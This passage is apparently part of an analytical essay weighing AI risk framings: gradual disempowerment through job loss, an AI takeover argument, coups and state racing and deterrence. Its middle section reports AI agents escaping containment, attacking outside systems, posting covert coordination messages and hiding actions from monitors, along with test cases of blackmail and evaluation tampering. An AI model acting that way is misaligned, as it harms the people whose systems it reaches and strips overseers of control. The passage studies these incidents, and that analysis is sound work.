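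Pensioners are a difficult case for this argument. In many democracies they do little paid work and live largely on state money, yet politicians are wary of offending them. Their influence comes from voting, which suggests that people can keep political power without being useful to employers. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries where other people still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and that nobody has seen a democracy in which everyone is in the pensioners' position. That's a fair answer, but it means their claim about elections is a guess about an untried situation.

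### Loyal AI, but loyal to whom?

The same online critique argues that well-aligned AI would prevent most of this problem, because people would have truthful advisers far more intelligent than any human expert. These advisers would warn a voter or a president if a policy was about to take away their influence. Handing decisions to such systems could then increase people's effective control, and refusing might be a serious mistake.

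Kulveit asked the critic to specify whom the AI would be aligned with. AI that works for the US government might serve it as an institution, and officials would then approve decisions that none of them really made. Or it might serve a particular person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship.

A company's AI can also do exactly what its owners want and still make things worse for everyone else. One co-author gave the example of clickbait, which people already produce for money. A firm that sells it could use perfectly obedient AI to make far more.

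Kulveit used the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, to show how formal authority can outlast real power. Medieval kings had a lot of control over customs duties and could spend the proceeds, but today's king has practically none. Another participant objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, rebels overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind, so British history looks more like a series of violent takeovers than gradual disempowerment. The objection undermines the example, but people can still hold an office without having any power.

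The participants also disagreed about how much misalignment gradual disempowerment requires. The critic thinks the scenario is most distinctive if AI stays mildly misaligned, but doubts that this could last. In the critic's view, millions of AIs doing research at great speed would either solve the problem or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would bring back the familiar worry about AI takeover. One co-author expects safer systems to perform noticeably worse, in which case competition could stop companies from using an alignment solution they already had.

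### Would people fight back?

Kulveit and colleagues expect trouble in one part of society to spread to others, because the same influence that keeps a system in check can also corrupt it. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. AI companies will have similar reasons to lobby against rules that cut their profits, and they will have more money to spend on it.

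Cowen replies that AI systems would have to act together against people, and he sees no reason why they would. He thinks Chinese and American systems are unlikely to collude, and he expects ownership to stay fairly spread out because people can copy good models cheaply. He adds that anyone today would be helpless if the rest of society united against them, but that this hardly ever happens except to serious criminals.

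Cowen's point about spread-out ownership is good, but his point about collusion doesn't address the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues, who explicitly assume no coordination among AI systems. Power looms ruined handloom weavers without any conspiracy, because each mill owner bought the cheaper machine.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a more damaging criticism from sociology, that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes things worse. People appear in it as onlookers, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters used a strike to demand limits on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals,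 who may be better at organising than weavers were.

Jedlička also doubts that events would follow the same course everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of job protection and social security, and China's government tightly controls its economy, so AI may spread at different speeds and with different results. That matters because Kulveit and colleagues describe the eventual disempowerment as global.

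The criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, because they discuss protest and expect automated policing to suppress it. They also think people can still intervene, and propose taxes, rules and better ways of measuring human influence. But they warn that if some countries hold back to protect their citizens, those that don't could overtake them.

The historical examples are also less reassuring than they look. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts and couldn't yet get good ones elsewhere. Resistance is likely and could change the outcome, but strikes work best while workers are still hard to replace.

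### Everyone, or everyone except a few?

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off, perhaps better off than today, but control less and less of what happens. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more art and reach wider audiences than ever but have little influence over the countries around them. The dividend society described earlier would be another example.

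In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making things that only humans want, though entertainment might still be very cheap. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this condition to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they don't understand.

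Relative disempowerment needs fewer assumptions, and governments would find it harder to notice because living standards could keep rising. But the critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* asks how even this could happen to *everyone*. Perhaps a few dozen people run the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies. With truthful AI advice, they would see the danger coming, and they are few enough to make a deal. On this view, they would more likely keep their power while everyone else lost theirs.

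One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that leaders might give up power knowingly. A chief executive could accept a deal that makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI takes over. Once some leaders accept, others have to do the same to keep up. Kulveit also doubts that a few dozen people really run a large state or company, since the person at the top often serves the organization more than he controls it.

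The critic then tried to build a convincing version of the story. In it, about 20 companies sell advanced AI, and people who hand more decisions to it get ahead of people who don't. They adopt beliefs that justify this, such as the idea that AI deserves to inherit the world, and they prefer flattering AI to truthful AI. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that give their owners a tiny benefit and spend over 99 per cent of their effort on their own goals. The critic found this more persuasive than expected, but still unlikely, partly because cultures often change as older generations die, and people in this world might live for a very long time.

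Estimates of the odds vary widely. The critic guesses that a future in which AI is aligned but all humans still lose power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who put the chance that humanity gradually hands control to AI and dies out as a result at 50 per cent, on top of other dangers. Both numbers are personal judgements, not based on a model or data.

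In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that thoughtful people who can discuss other arguments about existential risk keep shying away from the gradual disempowerment argument, though he calls his account subjective. Another explanation for their avoidance is that *Gradual Disempowerment* never describes in concrete detail how the last powerful people would lose their power.

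### Coups and propaganda work faster

Someone who accepts the whole argument might still give other risks priority. A group that uses AI to seize a government could do in days what lost tax revenue might take decades to do, and the critic worries more about such coups. A slow process also gives people time to study it and respond, perhaps with the help of better AI. The critic therefore suggests leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until it has begun.

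Unreliable warning signs weaken the case for waiting. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise for some time before they collapse, so workers could be doing well shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

AI systems may be able to shape people's opinions without owning anything. In reply to the claim that rich humans would keep control of culture, Kulveit gave the example of anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan. The people behind them have almost no economic power, but he thinks they influence right-wing American debate and even Elon Musk's opinions. If he is right, this supports the claim that humans could lose influence, but it weakens the case for blaming job displacement, because such propaganda works just as well on people who have jobs.

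### Is unemployment the right name for the danger?

At a 2023 US Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Altman had called superhuman intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. People online mocked the remark, since Altman had meant extinction. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone thinks the two dangers may be more closely related than they sound, because if AI did almost all the work, people could become so powerless that they had little control over the resources they need to live.

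Whittlestone acknowledges that this assumes AI will do most cognitive tasks better than people, firms will automate a large majority of valuable work, and people will fail to keep high-level control of the AI systems in the economy. She considers these assumptions debatable but reasonable. The last one, however, is very close to the conclusion, because if people couldn't keep high-level control of AI in the economy, they would already have lost a great deal of control, whether or not they had jobs.

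Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, goes further in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), describing the two as "basically the same issue". She argues that companies will build AI agents that are better than people at everything but want the wrong things. Such an agent might kill everyone, but it could also win by ordinary means, such as earning and investing money, making alliances and persuading voters. Unemployment would be the most visible part of a much wider defeat. She finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still compete effectively in politics.

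Grace writes that if people lost only their jobs, the result would be an enormous and painful upheaval but probably not the end of humanity. In her account, more capable agents with different goals could cause both unemployment and extinction, though either could happen without the other. If she is right, a law that kept everyone in work would not remove the danger of extinction, because the agents would still be there.

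The connection also depends on her assumption that the agents have the wrong goals. If their goals were right, AI could take every job and still leave people in charge, just as a good employee works for a firm without taking it over.

Participants in a long forum debate disagreed about whether technological unemployment should be the main concern about AI. Those who thought it should be argued that if people stayed useful, AI systems would trade with them, or even enslave them, rather than let them die. On this view, human uselessness is the root of the existential risk.

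Their opponents replied that being outcompeted is different from being unemployed. Comparative advantage can leave people with work, though perhaps at wages too low to live on. Many retired people are content without jobs, and a landowner could have a cheap robot farm her land even if her own labour had become useless. The disaster, they argued, would be an AI system taking the land by force, and "unemployment" is the wrong word for that.

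That distinction is correct, but the landowner still needs something to stop the AI system from taking the land. Today, police officers and courts do that. If AI systems did most policing, the landowner's security would depend on whether those systems were aligned and on who gave them orders.

### What would have to be true?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. Mass unemployment could take away much of most people's influence, but that loss would become permanent only with several further developments.

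For job displacement to cost humans control, AI would have to replace people in the jobs that keep power in check, as well as in the jobs that produce goods. Even with 40 per cent of workers unemployed, a government whose soldiers, judges and tax officials are human still needs the cooperation of people who can refuse. A government with an automated army may not need that cooperation, even if everyone has a job. Whittlestone suggests considering whether some categories of job, including parts of politics and infrastructure, should be reserved for humans for this reason.

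Job displacement by itself could cost humans control only if voters and workers failed to act while they still had leverage. They might fail to act because governments were competing with one another, companies lobbied successfully, or growing incomes made the problem seem unimportant. Evidence from oil states suggests that established democracies are more likely than other states to act in time.

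Job displacement would end human control worldwide only if people lost control in enough countries, or if the countries where they lost it became strong enough to dominate the rest. Otherwise people somewhere could still change course, and others could learn from them.

Finally, the people at the top would also have to lose control or become impossible to remove. Otherwise the result would be a larger version of the seized state described earlier. That could be just as bad for everyone outside the ruling group, but a rival or successor might one day undo it.

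Unemployment makes some of these developments more likely but doesn't cause any of them by itself. A government that wanted early warning of a loss of human control would learn less from the unemployment rate than from how many soldiers, police and officials would have to refuse an order to make the government back down.

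## Could humans lose control before jobs disappear?

The slow route to disempowerment starts with firms replacing workers. An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes, could start inside one company's data centre while unemployment was still at 4.1 per cent. The system responsible might never have been used by customers.

### The takeover argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the bleakest recent version of the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. More cautious writers reason through the same steps.

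AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly everything, including the skills that bring power, such as planning, science, persuasion and hacking. They might fail, but they have made quick progress.

Such systems would then act on goals of their own. A chess program has a goal in the sense that it keeps finding moves that lead towards checkmate, whatever its opponent does. Companies train AI agents to persist in the same way, since customers want an agent that finishes the job when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that this persistence also gives a model more chances to do things nobody wanted.

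The next step in the argument is that these goals differ from what people want. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour because they can't write a goal into it directly, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. A model trained on human approval might learn to help people, or it might learn to win approval. Both goals lead to behaviour that looks the same until the model becomes good enough at deception to win approval without helping.

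Finally, power is useful for almost any goal. Suppose a system's only aim is to prove theorems. Money would buy more computers, which would let it prove more theorems, and it couldn't prove any if people switched it off. The idea that systems with very different aims have reason to seek the same means is called *instrumental convergence*. A system that understood its situation would also have reason to behave well while people could still stop it.

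In the sceptical paper *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) notes that Yudkowsky and Soares present the outcome as certain, not just probable. A reader can accept the steps without accepting that certainty. A takeover requires all four steps to be true and the attempt to succeed, which makes five conditions. If each is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones hold, the chance of a takeover is about 33 per cent. If each is 50 per cent likely, it is about 3 per cent. People who disagree moderately about each condition can therefore reach estimates that differ about tenfold.

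### Why employment figures might give no warning

AI companies usually use their strongest models themselves before anyone else can. In the July report, OpenAI described giving its staff limited access to a model built for long tasks. The staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. It added that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. Astra was not yet on sale, so it could not have affected hiring at other firms.

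AI research is the job that matters most for a takeover. If AI could do it, this might lead to *recursive self-improvement*, which the journalist Derek Thompson describes as a model that builds a better model, which then builds an even better one. The takeover argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, but that process would leave people much less time to react.

Automating AI research would barely affect the labour market. Suppose AI replaced 10,000 researchers at the leading laboratories and none of them found other work. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.006 percentage points, far less than the 0.1-point steps in which the government publishes it.

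Companies need revenue, so they probably won't keep a valuable model to themselves for long, and the public could use a version of Astra by November. But a model's release only starts the slow process, described earlier, in which firms reorganise before they get much benefit from AI. Employment figures therefore lag behind capability by the time a model stays in the laboratory plus the time employers take to adapt to it.

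Governments could instead monitor what the laboratories' unreleased models do, but they depend on the companies to tell them. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into restricted parts of an Australian government health-statistics site in June, and that the Australian authorities heard about it in September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records.

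### What happened in the laboratories in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and compromised accounts on four services. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

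On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI meant to keep offline gained limited internet access while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models.

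BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after it used teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its defences and fixed the ones they found. A wider review was already under way by then, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the company now trains its models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much faster than the earlier two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds are counted from when the order arrives, and in September the automatic shutdown did not happen.

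OpenAI has also changed its mind about when a company should have to show that a model is safe. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This makes sense, because a check before release comes too late if the model causes harm during training.

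Anthropic's Claude models also attacked the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic later edited the record of one incident to make it clearer to the model that it was not in a simulation, then ran the model again. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged that real harm had become more likely. It is therefore hard to explain the behaviour just by saying the model thought it was in a simulation.

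Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder cases. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and obtained data it was not supposed to have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

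Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. That claim was already hard to defend, because Anthropic had disclosed the first attacks on outside organisations less than three weeks earlier.

### How far were these incidents from a takeover?

The September incident is a small example of instrumental convergence. No one has reported that the model was trained to seek internet access, but access was useful for answering a question. The incidents fell well short of a takeover, though they differed between the two companies. OpenAI's agents had also been posting hidden messages on public websites. Senator Blumenthal (2026), who three years earlier had taken Altman's warning about extinction to be about jobs, wrote to the company demanding an explanation.

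| What a takeover would need | What the incidents involved |
|---|---|
| A goal beyond the assigned task | Anthropic found that its models never stopped trying to solve the exercises it had set them. OpenAI's September model was working on its research question. |
| Many AI agents working together | Each Anthropic incident involved a single copy of Claude. Blumenthal describes OpenAI's agents using public websites to coordinate. |
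| Concealment | Claude never tried to hide evidence of what it had done. OpenAI's agents posted nearly 20,000 covert messages over several weeks before the company noticed. |
| Resistance to being stopped | In some cases Claude tried to stop the task itself. An employee was able to end OpenAI's September run by hand. |

The largest gap is between a model that reaches the internet for a few hours and one that could keep running while companies, police forces and governments tried to shut it down. In these incidents, humanity did not lose control of anything it could not quickly take back.

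The reassuring entries in the table come mostly from one company's account of its own models, which can include only what the company noticed. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. BNN Bloomberg reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

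If a capable but dangerous AI system would behave well until it could take control, a clean record doesn't distinguish it from a safe one. Taken too far, this reasoning makes the takeover argument impossible to test. Researchers try to get around the problem by building scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic has described models protecting another model against a user's instructions, or trying to influence an evaluation. In earlier tests, models from several companies resorted to blackmail, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests.

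That progress is evidence that misalignment can be fixed. It is weaker evidence about situations nobody has thought to test, and in July OpenAI's staff found failures in such situations.

### Warnings from the people building it

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and thought both companies were acting irresponsibly. He left because he expected self-improving AI to produce superhuman systems that could "acquire real power and resources", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). His explanation included the last step of the takeover argument and did not mention unemployment.

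Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff sound calmer in public than in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems, added that more senior employees are generally more worried.

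The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had given a similar warning a day earlier, saying the world was not ready for a rapid rise in AI. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support a way to deliberately pace AI development.

Hubinger's figure is very high by the standards of the cost-benefit models discussed earlier. A 10 per cent risk over ten years is ten times the baseline risk in Charles Jones's model of safety spending, and equals about 1 per cent a year, the rate Jones made up for his first model. But Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and he gave no calculation with it.

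Hubinger nevertheless considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Anthropic (2025) had argued the same about its summer 2025 models in a report on whether they might cause a catastrophe through their own actions. This is consistent with the 10 per cent figure, which is about systems that don't exist yet, so tests of today's models can do little to confirm or refute it.

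Critics accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would shut out competitors. The charge doesn't fit Coxon well. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his shares in Anthropic vested, and he was two months short of the date. That is good evidence that he is sincere about the danger, but not that he is right about it.

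Insiders can also sincerely share a mistaken belief. People who think AI might end the world are more likely than others to take a job in AI safety, so the opinions of people who work in the field aren't a random sample of expert opinion. The computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement, but three years later people still direct the research.

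The insiders' one advantage over their critics is that they have seen the unreleased models. Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Outsiders can't judge how serious that is until someone independent examines the models, as several proposed laws would require.

### What the sceptics get right

El Louadi makes the broadest case against the takeover argument. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, setting off an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi points out that sixty years later nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, and that human researchers had made every major advance in how AI systems are built. On this view, the long absence of self-improvement should make people more doubtful of Good's idea. El Louadi also thinks talk of extinction distracts from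 present harms.

For most of those sixty years, though, no computer could write a useful program, so the absence of self-improving programs was no surprise. The evidence from recent years is more relevant, but part of it is out of date. El Louadi was writing in November 2025, and a year later AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Good's intelligence explosion has not happened, because people still choose what to work on and decide what to keep, but it is no longer safe to assume that humans do all the important research.

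El Louadi also argues that progress is getting more expensive. Spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the annual improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains on any test shrink as scores approach 100 per cent, even if the models are improving as fast as ever.

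The paper treats flattery as a reassuring sign, since a model that tells users what they want to hear seems too deferential to seize power. But developers wanted honest answers, and their models learned to flatter because people reward it. This is a mild, familiar case of a system learning a goal that differs from the intended one.

El Louadi makes a stronger case for separating observable risks, including lost jobs, from speculative ones, including misaligned superintelligence, but the contrast is still too sharp. The evidence given for lost jobs is a forecast that more than 300 million are "at risk", and researchers still disagree about whether AI has caused the job losses among young workers. Misaligned behaviour has already been documented in existing systems, and only its extension to superintelligence remains speculative.

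Acemoglu's doubts about superintelligence concern the premise about capability. He thinks the laboratories are producing a distorted kind of intelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, quotes his complaint about the AI debate that "there is a tendency to escalate everything".

An AI with uneven abilities could still be dangerous, depending on where it is strong. Kapoor and colleagues observed that AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer. Hacking is one of these, because an attempt to break into a system either works or doesn't. Holding on to power, however, would require judging people, making alliances and recovering from surprises over months or years, and AI has so far been weaker at such open-ended work. Acemoglu's doubts are therefore a good reason to expect serious accidents and cyberattacks well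 before any successful takeover. They are less reassuring if AI improves in its weak areas.

*AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*, a paper on technology policy, argues that claims about AI autonomy rest on laboratory anecdotes. That is a fair description of the blackmail tests, in which researchers invented the company, the employees and the secret, but it doesn't cover the incidents in 2026 in which agents acted without permission on real websites and real companies' systems. Most of those agents were in training or evaluation at the time, so the incidents are weaker evidence of how AI behaves in ordinary use.

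The same paper argues, correctly, that physical limits bind any machine. But they also bind people, and a limit protects humanity only if it stops AI before AI is strong enough to take over. The argument is more useful when applied to AI's dependence on people. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and people still run the power stations and chip factories. A system that wiped out humanity in the next few years would probably destroy itself too, so those who accept the takeover argument have reason to expect that extinction, if it comes, will come later than loss of control.

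Until robots could do that work, an AI system in power would need people to keep doing it, so unemployment might stay low. The system could pay, deceive or threaten these workers, as human rulers have done, and they could strike only if they knew they were working for it.

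## Where do the political and military framings fit?

The political and military framings both concern contests that some humans win, whereas an AI takeover would leave every human on the losing side. People who hold the political framing fear that very few humans will control AI, and people who hold the military framing fear that a rival state will. Both fears make sense even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want.

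### Ruling without willing soldiers

A ruler who wants to break the law has usually needed thousands of people to help. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. With AI, plotters would need to replace only the people whose refusal could stop them, so a coup could happen before the slow shift in tax revenue described earlier.

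Researchers who study AI-enabled coups worry about whom AI systems obey. Suppose an army replaces most of its infantry with robots and sets them to follow the head of government. If that leader cancels an election and sends the army onto the streets, the robots would follow the order when conscripts might hesitate. An engineer at an AI company could also secretly train a model to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. If the army and police later built their own systems on that model, those systems might inherit the hidden loyalty.

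A few people could also gain power by having sole use of the strongest AI. A company's unreleased model might do the work of thousands of planners, hackers and propagandists who would otherwise have to be persuaded to join a plot and might report it. Armies still consist mostly of people, though, so even with such a model, plotters without robots would need human soldiers to hold a capital city.

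An obvious safeguard against coups is to build military AI that refuses illegal orders, as soldiers are supposed to. But a robot that can refuse a president's illegal orders might also refuse lawful ones, and the European Union's definition of loss of control includes people being unable to reliably direct a model. Someone worried about coups and someone worried about AI takeover might therefore disagree about whether the robot should be able to refuse orders at all. One compromise is a robot that can refuse orders but never resists being switched off, so that a coup leader could disable it but not use it.

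In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) introduces the political framing with an episode of the cartoon *Love, Death & Robots*. A laboratory accident creates a superintelligent yogurt, which demands a hundred-year lease on Ohio and threatens to help China if it doesn't get one. It gives the US government a plan to eliminate the national debt and warns officials to follow it exactly. They don't, the economy collapses, and the yogurt takes supreme power in return for a rescue. Carvalho reads the yogurt as the human elite that will emerge from the AI revolution with new forms of power, though most viewers would assume it stands for AI. He writes that rule by such people "may not be much better than AI Armageddon".

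In Carvalho's account of how this might happen, governments that want growth and fear foreign competition exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, which helps those companies buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics. The state then makes the companies its security partners. Eventually they could punish a whole country by cutting off its access to AI. Once machines did the work and the fighting, the elite might see no reason for everyone else to exist.

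Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme. He also concedes that the companies' market power depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up, so cheap copies of the best models would weaken this part of the argument. A people can outlive most tyrannies, so the comparison with Armageddon is fair only for the version in which the elite lets everyone else die.

The European Delphi study is weak evidence that experts share these worries. Its figures of 55 per cent for concentration of power and 32 per cent for economic disruption represent 12 and seven people. *Governing rapid technological change*, published in December 2025, reports that the researchers invited 203 specialists in digital and AI policy. Only 22 answered the first round, in April and May 2024: eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other non-profits, five EU policymakers and two people from industry. Each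 could choose up to three risks to democratic societies, so the same person could have chosen both concentration of power and economic disruption. The option about power also referred specifically to AI companies, which makes it a better measure of concern about monopoly than about coups. Five people chose the safety and security of advanced AI.

### The fear of coming second

The usual military argument is that a country should build the most powerful AI before its rivals do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs this argument and then disputes it. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon and that a rival is racing to build it, or will be. It also assumes that whoever controls AGI first will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else, and that a nation's safety depends on who gains it.

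If all this is true, the two countries seem to face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. The table shows the value of each outcome to one country, first according to supporters of racing and then after two corrections by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

| Outcome | Case for racing | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
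| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't race, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival does. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race because racing makes catastrophe more likely, including through loss of control. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or use it in their safety work, before a stronger one replaces it. Safety tests also become less useful if nobody is willing to stop when they show that a model is dangerous. There is less time to pass laws and negotiate treaties. A race could even start a nuclear war, for example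 if AI became good enough at finding hidden submarines to make a first strike tempting.

They put a lower value on winning because a small lead may not be enough for domination, and a large one is hard to get. Rivals can steal the leading models, imitate them or sabotage the data centres. They report that AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where only level five would stop the best state hackers.

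These corrections alone don't defeat the case for racing. If the rival's choice is fixed, racing still never scores worse than holding back, and it scores better if the rival races. The case against racing also depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If racing makes the rival certain to race, then racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 3 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the rival races even if the first country holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if p is below two-thirds. With the uncorrected values, racing would be worth 2 and p would have to be below one-third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as a ranking, so these thresholds are illustrations.

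In mid-2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no real race to AGI was under way. Their evidence, now more than a year old, was that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were releasing many frontier models for anyone to download. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, a scenario they consider unrealistic.

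### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), starts from the same fear of a rival's lead but recommends deterrence. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state trying to build superintelligence threatens other states because it could dominate them if it succeeds, and could leave every state facing an AI that nobody controls if it fails.

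Other states therefore have reason to stop the project before it is finished. They could start with spying, move on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expects this response, none has much to gain from attempting such a project. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

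Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to a race partly because officials afraid of losing might accept a 10% or greater risk that AI escapes control. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want some of the capabilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, and neither side could check that the other had stopped.

The same difficulty affects deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't reliably observe one another's progress. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. A state might bomb a harmless data centre by mistake, or miss a breakthrough that came from a better algorithm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, so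 deterrence could only be a temporary measure. If laboratories became very good at stopping hackers, states might be able to threaten them only with missiles.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that building superintelligence gives states a reason to fight with or without a deterrence policy, and that agreed measures could make their impulse towards sabotage less dangerous. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't solve the problem of how an intelligence agency would detect a new algorithm inside a rival's laboratory.

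### Should a government delay a stronger model?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger AI model can help build the next one. The plan also includes risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Suppose a government is deciding whether to make its leading company wait 90 days before training a stronger model.

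The main argument for waiting is about controlling the AI itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from models that weak. He considers today's models a "gold mine" of such lessons, and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He fears that without more caution, a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

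An official who holds the military framing would first ask how close the rival is. A 90-day delay would cut a six-month lead to about three months, but it would turn a two-month lead into a lag of about a month. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, opposes even a testing agency. Fortune (2026) reports that he called it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and warned of long queues. He said the agency would handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same limits. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes a similar objection to Amodei's plan. Officials who agreed with them would train the model now, perhaps in secret so that the rival couldn't copy it.

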